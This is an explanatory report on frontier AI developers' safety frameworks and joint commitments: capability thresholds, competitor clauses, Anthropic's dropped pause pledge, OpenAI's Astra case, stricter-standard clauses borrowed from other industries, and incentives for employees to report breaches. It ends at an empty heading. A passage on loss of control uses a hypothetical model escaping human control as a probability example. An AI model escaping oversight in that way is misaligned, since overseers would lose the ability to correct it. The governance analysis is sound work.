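# Joint safety commitments among frontier AI developers and protection for people who report breaches

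## What developers promise, and why joint promises are hard to keep

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2023 these companies have promised, in various forms, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model they cannot make safe. A company may make such a promise alone or as part of a joint commitment, a safety promise that several companies make in one text. California and the European Union now require by law some of what used to be voluntary.

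A joint safety commitment does little good unless somebody notices when a company breaks it, and the people most likely to notice are those who work there. The study of joint commitments therefore has to consider how employment law treats an employee who reports a broken promise.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers give most of the detail of their promises in safety frameworks, documents that set out which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the central mechanism as an "if-then commitment", in which the company fixes in advance both a capability level and the specific step it will take if a model reaches that level.

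The usual framework has four parts. Capability thresholds describe the abilities that count as dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Evaluations are tests of how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are the protections a company must have in place once a model reaches a threshold, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and guarding its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Conditions for stopping are the circumstances in which the company will withhold a model from release, or stop developing it, because the safeguards are not ready.

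*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for release, nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and the other four contained no promise to stop building a model.

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in 2026 is an example of a framework in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a goal. If a model reaches that level, the company must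 halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, disclosed that the company's tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. By then the company had also strengthened its safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged this refusal rate,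 together with its other protections, sufficient for release.

The framework does seem to have changed what the company did. But OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and then judged its own remedy. A White House official described the company's notice to the government as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The stopping rule is also weaker than it looks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a rule like this a score of 50%, because the company has to specify adequate safeguards but doesn't have to show that they work, and because the rule takes effect only once a model has passed the Critical threshold. A model could be dangerous for some time before anyone detected the danger.

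### Four kinds of promise

How firmly a promise binds a company depends a good deal on where the company made it.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its employees an updated policy on reporting violations of its safety framework and protecting those who report. It didn't publish the update until 24 March, so until then nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was following the new text.

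Anyone can read a developer's published safety policy, but the developer can change it. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The February 2026 version dropped a central promise, which Duffy and Eadicicco described in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). They reported that the old policy had required the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic broke no rule by removing the clause, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

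A joint commitment is harder to amend quietly because several companies have signed it. Six American companies signed a recent example, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation for the large developers. A company that breaks such a promise risks its reputation and perhaps some goodwill in Washington.

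A legal duty is a promise or rule that a public authority can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. So each company has a legal duty to follow a document it wrote itself. But a company may have more than one such document. OpenAI has designated a second one, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and under the EU's code of practice. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Readers therefore cannot assume that a firm promise in either company's better-known framework is legally enforceable.

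A breach is a failure to do what a commitment, code or law requires. Publishing a commitment gives outsiders a text to judge a breach against. Researchers can grade a framework before anything goes wrong, and reporters can notice when a company removes a clause. When a company announces a delay, as OpenAI did with Astra, anyone can look up whether its framework called for one.

Outsiders cannot learn what happens inside a company from what it publishes. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise them. Its employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the recommendation that its internal Safety Advisory Group based on them. If a team skipped a test, an insider could know that, while an outsider who had read the framework would know only that the test was due.

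### The arithmetic of a skipped test

Suppose a company has promised to run a test that would delay a release by several weeks. The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative size matters. The company gains 10 by quietly skipping the test. If others find out, it loses 40 in reputation, customers and fines.

With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.10 × 40 = 4. That is less than the gain of 10, so a company that compares only these two amounts skips the test. With a 40% chance, the expected loss is 0.40 × 40 = 16, and the company runs the test. Its choice changes at 25%, where the expected loss equals the gain.

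Heavier penalties could have the same effect, but at a 10% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 100, and a purely voluntary promise carries no fine. Raising the chance of detection is often more practical, and employees can help do this by reporting breaches. Suppose that outsiders, including external evaluators (outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety practices), catch one skipped test in ten. Suppose also that there is an independent one-in-three chance that an employee reports the omission to somebody who exposes it. The omission stays hidden only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The chance of detection therefore rises from 10% to 40%, which is enough to make the company run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

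The employee faces a similar calculation. Suppose that stopping the breach is worth 20 to the employee and that a report has an even chance of stopping it, so reporting is worth 10. But the employer may retaliate, which means punishing the employee for the report, such as by dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. Suppose that retaliation would mean a loss of 60 for the employee. If the chance of retaliation is 30%, the expected loss is 18 and the employee stays silent. If legal or company protection cuts that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 6 and the employee reports. Protected disclosures, which are reports that the law or a company policy forbids the employer to punish, are meant to lower the chance of retaliation in this way.

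Protection alone may not be enough to get a breach reported. If the person who receives the report has no power over the company, the report might have a 10% chance of doing any good instead of 50%. It is then worth only 2 to the employee, less than the expected loss of 6 that remains with protection, so the breach stays hidden.

Real people and companies are less calculating than this. Some employees will report a breach whatever the consequences for them, and some companies will run a test because their own researchers want to know the result. But a system of promises is fragile if it works only when everyone is conscientious.

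### Why the conduct of rivals matters

So far the gain from skipping the test has been fixed at 10, but in a race it would depend on what rivals do. If they skip their own tests and release first, a company that waits loses ground, so the gain from skipping might rise to 20. An expected loss of 16 would then no longer deter the company, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% before it complied. A joint promise is hard to keep because each signatory's motive for keeping it depends on what it believes the others are doing, which it usually cannot see.

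Anthropic gave a closely related reason for its February revision, a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. It has also adopted commitments that depend on its competitors, under which it aims to stay in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A later revision made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not commit it to pausing.

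The argument has some force, since one company's pause may do little if every other company carries on. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop. A joint commitment is the obvious solution because all the signatories bind themselves at once, but each must trust that the others are complying. If an engineer at one company can safely report a skipped test, rival companies have more reason to trust that company and keep their own promises.

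OpenAI deals with the same worry through a competitor clause, which lets it relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These are real limits, though OpenAI itself assesses whether it has met them.

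### When promises differ

A large developer may now have duties under its own framework, one or more joint commitments and the laws of several jurisdictions, and these duties will not always match. For example, a company's framework might promise six weeks of outside testing, and the company might later sign a joint commitment that requires two weeks.

A precedence rule determines which of two differing commitments a company must follow. One type, the floor clause, makes the joint text a minimum, so a company's own stricter promise stays in force. Another, the stricter-standard clause, is already used in other industries and applies the more protective of the two standards. If a joint text has no precedence rule, the company can argue that the newer, weaker promise has replaced the older one, and it may be hard to prove otherwise.

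For any pledge, code, statute or company policy in this field, three questions matter most:

1. Which standard governs when commitments differ?
2. Who can safely report a breach? The answer may differ for employees, contractors and people who have left, and it may depend on whether the report goes to a manager, a regulator or the press.
3. Who can make a company comply? It could be a court, a regulator or the other signatories, and sometimes it is nobody.

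## The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the company frameworks that followed

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight commitments about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These were the leading AI companies' first major commitments to a government.

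The signatories promised to have testers from inside and outside the company attack new models to find out what harm the models can do, a practice called "red-teaming". They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, and publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The other commitments cover marking AI-generated audio and images, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

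### How the 2023 text fits with other promises

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has no section on conflicts between promises, but some sentences in its opening paragraphs work as precedence rules. Under one of them, companies "may make additional commitments beyond those included here." This resembles a floor clause but is weaker, because it permits stricter promises without holding companies to them. Since the joint text plainly leaves room for such promises, the company from the earlier example, which promised six weeks of outside testing in its own framework, cannot easily argue that signing the joint text cancelled the six weeks. But if the company later cuts its own rule to two weeks, it still complies with the joint text, which requires outside testing but sets no length.

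The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. Since this wording refers to the issues covered and not to how strict the rules are, a weak law on the security of model weights could end a stronger voluntary promise. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a law that covers two of the eight commitments ends those two or all of them. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same issues, so a signatory could argue that part of its pledge has lapsed, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it is right.

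The scope of the pledge changed between the first and second rounds of signing. In July 2023, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company some way behind the leaders might never have built a model that counted. The September wording compares a new model with the same company's current best, so it also covers companies behind the leaders. It still excludes models even slightly weaker than the company's best, however dangerous they are.

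The pledge gives employees no way to report a breach. Its reward schemes are for people who discover weaknesses in AI systems, so they don't cover a report that a company skipped a round of red-teaming. The only passage about insiders requires each company to guard against the theft of model weights with a program to detect insider threats. The pledge also sets no penalty for a breach and creates no body to check compliance.

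### Sixteen companies scored on their pledges

Two years later, outside researchers scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The three indicators for weight security, for instance, were whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs an insider-threat program, and whether it allows only staff who need the weights to access them.

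A company earned a point if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find further documents. They counted only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and did not use press reports or leaks.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The average for weight security was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Across the three weight security indicators, the companies together earned about eight of 48 possible points.

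These numbers measure how much companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from how much they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, for security reasons. The commitment also fits a few signatories poorly because they largely do not develop models. Apple's score needs some allowance too, because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

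The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores. Larger companies with established safety teams probably have more to publish. Membership may also have raised the scores directly, because several indicators concern sharing information through such a forum.

The study's criticism of the pledge's design is more persuasive than its ranking of the companies. The White House obtained public promises without creating any means of monitoring them, and much of the wording is too vague to show what would count as keeping them. For example, one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The researchers wanted each commitment to state its goal and the evidence that would show success, and to apply only to companies for which it makes sense. They also suggested that signatories publish a report six months after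 signing, which could show whether a company had changed its conduct. The study could not determine this, because a company that scored well may have been doing the same things before it signed.

### Seoul and the move to company thresholds

In May 2024, companies signed the next large joint commitment, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit. These took a different approach by having each company set its own capability thresholds and publish its own safety framework.

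Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in late 2023, so the Seoul commitments spread an existing practice. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* says it is in line with the commitments the company signed in Seoul.

This arrangement largely avoids conflict between the joint commitment and a company's own promises, because the joint commitment refers to the company's framework. But it also allows two signatories to comply when one stops at a level of risk that the other accepts. A company that raises its threshold changes the standard by which others would judge it, and there is no shared numerical limit on how high it can set that threshold.

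Letting each company write its own framework had some advantages in 2024. Nobody knew how to define a dangerous level of capability precisely, and companies could try different definitions. Outsiders could also compare the frameworks.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, then scored twelve frameworks on every criterion. For each score, they gave their reasons and suggested an improvement.

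Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best score achieved on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
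| Risk treatment: safeguards and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis: limits on risk and ways to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to copy. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and Anthropic was the only company to describe a similar post in detail. A company can appoint an auditor without solving any scientific problem, so the difficulty of measuring what a new kind of model can do does not fully explain the low totals.

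The typical company's 18% is a grade for its documents, not the share of necessary safety work it does. A company may do more or less than its document promises. SaferAI's researchers mainly checked whether a commitment was present, and the scores involve judgement. It may be too soon to expect a young industry to resemble aviation, but the peer ceiling partly answers that objection, because it consists entirely of promises that some AI company had already made.

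The most important finding for breaches is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause in development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Such vague wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company broke its promise, a problem that also affects the allegation that OpenAI breached its framework with a model named GPT-5.3-Codex. Employees with inside knowledge face much the same difficulty in reporting a breach, because the rules let management do what it considers appropriate.

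### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Several frameworks also measure a company's risk against what its competitors do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (October 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. They found it, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks then published: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

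The practice relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be fixed, such as a world without AI or the models available in a given year. It can also be a competitor's latest model, in which case it changes whenever the competitor releases a new one.

Suppose a company builds a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company has a fixed limit, it must withhold the model until its safeguards work, regardless of what other companies are selling. If it judges risk relative to rivals, and one of them already offers the same help with poor safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release would change little and go ahead with weaker safeguards than it had planned.

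Williams and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI added the clause that lets it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards". Besides meeting the conditions already described, OpenAI promises to share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's position has changed more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments and in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be "small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

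By contrast, the current text from Anthropic, version 3.4 of July 2026, lists situations in which the conduct of competitors obliges Anthropic to be more careful. A model counts as "highly capable" if it can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models and there is strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

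Neither rule covers what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. If it decides to proceed partly because others impose similar risks and the risk across the industry is high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison played a major role, the decision also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. None of these requirements limits the risk the company may accept.

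The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had no such wording. The September 2025 version allowed security levels to change if a model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It also warned that its security recommendations would work only if the whole field applied them. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raised the standard of security against misuse but still relied on the company's own judgement with "limited external accountability".

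Meta made the comparison with rivals part of its threshold. Under its 2025 framework, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, one that would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this meant that two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall short of the threshold because neither was unique. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, the test is instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the catastrophe. A model can do that even if a rival's model would do the same, so on this point Meta has moved closer to a fixed limit.

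### The case for watching rivals, and GovAI's reply

The companies' main reason is the collective action problem that Anthropic cited for its 2026 revision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI argues more narrowly that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the world's total risk once someone else has released a dangerous system without safeguards.

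In a June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that fixed baselines "could handicap development" if other developers proceed with weaker safeguards. It also warned that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in danger, and did not choose between the two.

Williams and colleagues first reply that a company can rarely know the three things the argument requires: that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to measure even their own models. They often keep their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate a rival's.

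Even with perfect information, the total risk might well rise. Someone who wants help with a weapon might use a popular AI model whose safeguards hold. A less familiar model would help, but this person may not have heard of it or may find it hard to set up. If the popular model's developer relaxes its safeguards because the other model exists, the person gets the help. An attacker may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

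The argument is weaker still for accidents, because one company's carelessness does not make another's harmless. A second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will harm more people because it exposes more people to that advice. For loss of control, GovAI's example is a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second such model raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2% (1 − 0.99²), assuming the two are independent.

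GovAI's other objection is that small increases add up. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each company treats a 5% rise in total risk as too small to matter. If six companies each relax their safeguards once and raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by about 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). If they all do it again, the total is about 80% above where it started, even though each of the twelve decisions met the 5% test. A fixed limit of 20% above the starting level would have blocked the fourth decision.

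Safeguards might also collapse quickly. If one company cuts its protections, every competitor with a suitable clause can cite that company and cut its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival offers some defence, since it prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer. If every developer made that promise, no clause could start the decline, because one developer would first have to cut its protections without a rival to cite. But some developers have made no such promise, and the rule lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards to just above theirs.

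The critics are more convincing about accidents and loss of control than about deliberate misuse. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, with no working safeguards, then strict limits on another company's model may protect few people from a determined attacker. Williams and colleagues accept that lower safeguards can seem reasonable in such a case, but conclude that the practice needs much closer scrutiny before anyone treats it as normal. They point out that no airline could expect a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. A frontier developer that relies on a competitor clause has no such regulator to ask and decides for itself.

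### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The clearest example of a company giving up a fixed limit is Anthropic's policy revision of 24 February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic had made that promise only indirectly in the original 2023 policy, writing that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a pause, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version was still firm. In it, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

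From October 2024 the old promise was not absolute, because the same policy contained the exception for a careless rival, which allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards on which a pause depended. Anthropic still had to meet its own standard unless it could show that an exception applied. In 2026 the strict standard became a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic now has to delay only in the situations it has listed.

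Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks their benefits justify those risks. This gives outsiders more information in some respects. But a promise to publish reasoning is much harder to break than the pause commitment, which Anthropic could have broken visibly.

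The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought the revision itself broke Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, so their complaint is really about reliance. Employees, customers and legislators had treated the pause as a promise, but it was worth less than they supposed because Anthropic could withdraw it just before it became hard to keep.

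The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. One of its thresholds is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It assessed that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

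The two statements can both be true, but the difference affects what the policy requires. The duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies when a particular model crosses the threshold. The promises to delay apply when Anthropic has developed such a model or will do so imminently. A forecast of the company's general rate of progress does not clearly trigger either. METR, an external evaluator, had already raised a related doubt in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

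Anthropic then delayed training its next frontier model anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the first stage from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in the general release of new models.

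This counts against the view that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it never meant to pause. The company accepted a delay that set it back in a close race, and Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. But Anthropic itself chose how long the delay would be and what standard it had to meet before resuming training. If it had chosen a two-week delay, or none, an employee who disagreed would have had no obvious breach to report.

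### The Summer 2026 safety index

Other developers have moved in the same direction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had cited conditions that depend on competitors, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost".

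Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The indicators cover actual harms, testing and public conduct as well as written policies, including those on whistleblowing. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, level with Google DeepMind. Meta rose to a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, even though its February revision had attracted more attention than any other company's retreat and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it.

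The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The evidence also predates Anthropic's latest policy and its November delay.

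The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare successive versions of a framework. Anthropic's versions plainly support the finding. SaferAI's researchers had also noticed in 2025 that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. Meta's new threshold shows that a company can tighten one part of a framework while loosening another, and a single grade tends to hide such differences.

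By the summer Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all three made their support conditional on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that each could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

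## Clauses that make the stricter standard govern in other industries

Clothing brands and project lenders have long dealt with overlapping standards. A garment factory may have to follow national labour law and the codes of several foreign buyers, and a power station may have to meet both its lender's and the government's pollution limits. Some of these codes contain a clause that makes the stricter standard govern.

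### How the clauses work

The Fair Labor Association's *Fair Labor Code* has the simplest wording. Companies that join the association agree to uphold the code in their supply chains. They must also obey local law, and where standards differ the association expects them to "apply the highest standard". Some provisions include this comparison. The minimum working age, for example, is 15 or the age at which compulsory schooling ends, whichever is higher, so a factory that hires a 15-year-old in a country where compulsory schooling ends at 16 breaks the code.

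The last paragraph of the Base Code of the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, contains a floor clause followed by a stricter-standard clause. Where the law and the code "address the same subject", companies should apply the provision "which affords the greater protection". This is more precise than "highest standard" because it specifies what to compare and how to measure it. For working hours, the comparison also includes collective agreements. If national law allows an ordinary week of 54 hours, the code's limit of 48 applies, but if a union has negotiated a limit of 40, that limit applies instead.

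Numerical limits are even easier to compare. Under the World Bank Group's *Environmental, Health, and Safety General Guidelines* (2007), a project should achieve "whichever is more stringent" when the host country's rules differ from the guidelines. The IFC, the group's arm for lending to private companies, now makes this a requirement. For a small engine that burns liquid fuel, the guideline limit is 50 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre of exhaust. The engine must meet that limit if national law allows 80, but must meet 30 if national law allows only 30.

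A project can use a weaker level than the guideline sets, but only with a "full and detailed justification" showing that the weaker level still protects health and the environment. The same engine might emit up to 100 milligrams if, for instance, cleaner fuel would cost too much, but it would still have to obey national law.

Private banks apply these guidelines to their own lending through the Equator Principles (2020), a voluntary set of rules for financing large projects. In countries listed as having robust environmental laws and institutions, a project normally only has to comply with national law. Elsewhere, it must meet the World Bank Group's standards or justify a deviation. The borrower promises in the loan contract to carry out its environmental plan, and the bank may declare a default if the borrower breaks that promise and doesn't fix the breach within an agreed period. A voluntary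 standard can therefore gain legal force through a contract. But the principles give no rights to anyone else, so people living beside a polluting plant depend on the bank to act.

All of these clauses cover only standards that already apply to the same company or project, so none of them binds a factory to a rival factory's promise. A rule binding every AI developer to the strictest promise of any signatory would go much further.

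### One deadline and three developers

Suppose three AI developers sign an agreement that requires each to report a serious safety incident within 15 days. Developer A has already promised to report within 24 hours, and developer B within 72 hours. Developer C has published no deadline of its own. Each has a serious safety incident at noon on 1 March.

Under a floor clause, A's report is due on 2 March, B's on 4 March and C's on 16 March. The common text adds nothing to what A and B had already promised, and its only benefit is to give C a deadline, which it previously lacked. If the text instead binds everyone to the strictest signatory's deadline, all three reports are due on 2 March.

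Competitor clauses have the opposite effect. If A and B have each reserved the right to match a weaker rival, both can cite C and wait until 16 March to report. If they must stay more protective than the rival, as OpenAI has promised to do, they need only report slightly earlier than C. Real competitor clauses have further conditions, but they also move developers toward the weaker standard.

| Rule | A's deadline | B's deadline | C's deadline |
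|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Floor clause | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Strictest signatory binds everyone | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Common minimum, but A and B may match the weakest rival | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Common minimum, but A and B must stay stricter than the weakest rival | Just under 15 days | Just under 15 days | 15 days |

In the last two rows, only the common text stops the decline. Without it, C would have no deadline, and A could cite that as a reason to drop its own.

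Binding every signatory to the strictest signatory's promise would remove most grounds for using a competitor clause, because no signatory that complied could be weaker than another. A developer outside the agreement could still give signatories grounds to use one. If A cited that outsider and relaxed its promise to 15 days, B's 72 hours would become the strictest promise. If B then did the same, everyone would be back at 15 days. The rule therefore needs to limit how a company may lower its promise.

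### When neither company is stricter overall

Suppose company A promises 24-hour reporting and two weeks of outside testing before a release, while company B promises 72-hour reporting and six weeks of testing. If the agreement applies the stricter promise clause by clause, both companies must report within 24 hours and allow six weeks of testing, a combination neither had offered.

If the agreement compares whole documents, somebody has to decide whether reporting two days sooner outweighs four extra weeks of testing. If A's document is judged stricter, B could cut its testing to two weeks and still claim to meet the stricter standard.

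ETI's phrase "same subject" suggests comparing individual clauses. This seems better for a safety agreement, since a company cannot use a generous protection in one area to justify a weaker one in another. However, the combined duties could cost more than either company had budgeted for. For example, A may have accepted a short reporting deadline because its testing was cheap. The comparison also has to include definitions. If A's 24-hour report is a two-line notice and B's 72-hour report is a full account of the causes, the two reports are not really on the same subject, and a company could reasonably owe both.

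More exactly, one promise is at least as strict as another if any conduct that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, a promise to report every incident within 24 hours is at least as strict as a promise to report every incident within 72 hours, because any developer that keeps the first also keeps the second.

An instruction to apply the "highest" standard does not settle which promise governs when neither is stricter overall. Suppose A promises only to report deaths, within 24 hours, and B promises to report every serious incident within 72 hours. A company that reports a death after 48 hours breaks A's promise but keeps B's, while one that never reports a serious injury breaks only B's.

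A company bound by two standards can usually meet both, for example by reporting deaths within 24 hours and other serious incidents within 72. It cannot if one standard requires it to publish a security flaw immediately and the other requires it to keep the flaw secret until it has a fix. The agreement has to state whose protection comes first in such conflicts and name someone to decide them.

The older codes deal with a few of these cases. Under the Equator Principles, national law prevails in a clear conflict. Where the law restricts trade unions, ETI expects an employer to help workers find other independent ways to bargain, which preserves some of the stricter rule's purpose without breaking the law. ETI also accepts either one day off in every seven or, where national law allows, two in every fourteen, without ranking them.

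Only published promises can sensibly count in these comparisons. C might have an internal rule to report incidents within 12 hours. If that rule counted under the agreement, A and B could break a deadline they had never seen, and C could change that deadline overnight.

Under a floor clause, C's internal rule might still bind C in principle. But if C took ten days to report, outsiders would see only that it had met the 15-day limit. An employee who wanted to prove that C had broken its own rule would have to disclose that rule, perhaps violating a confidentiality agreement.

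### Would companies still sign?

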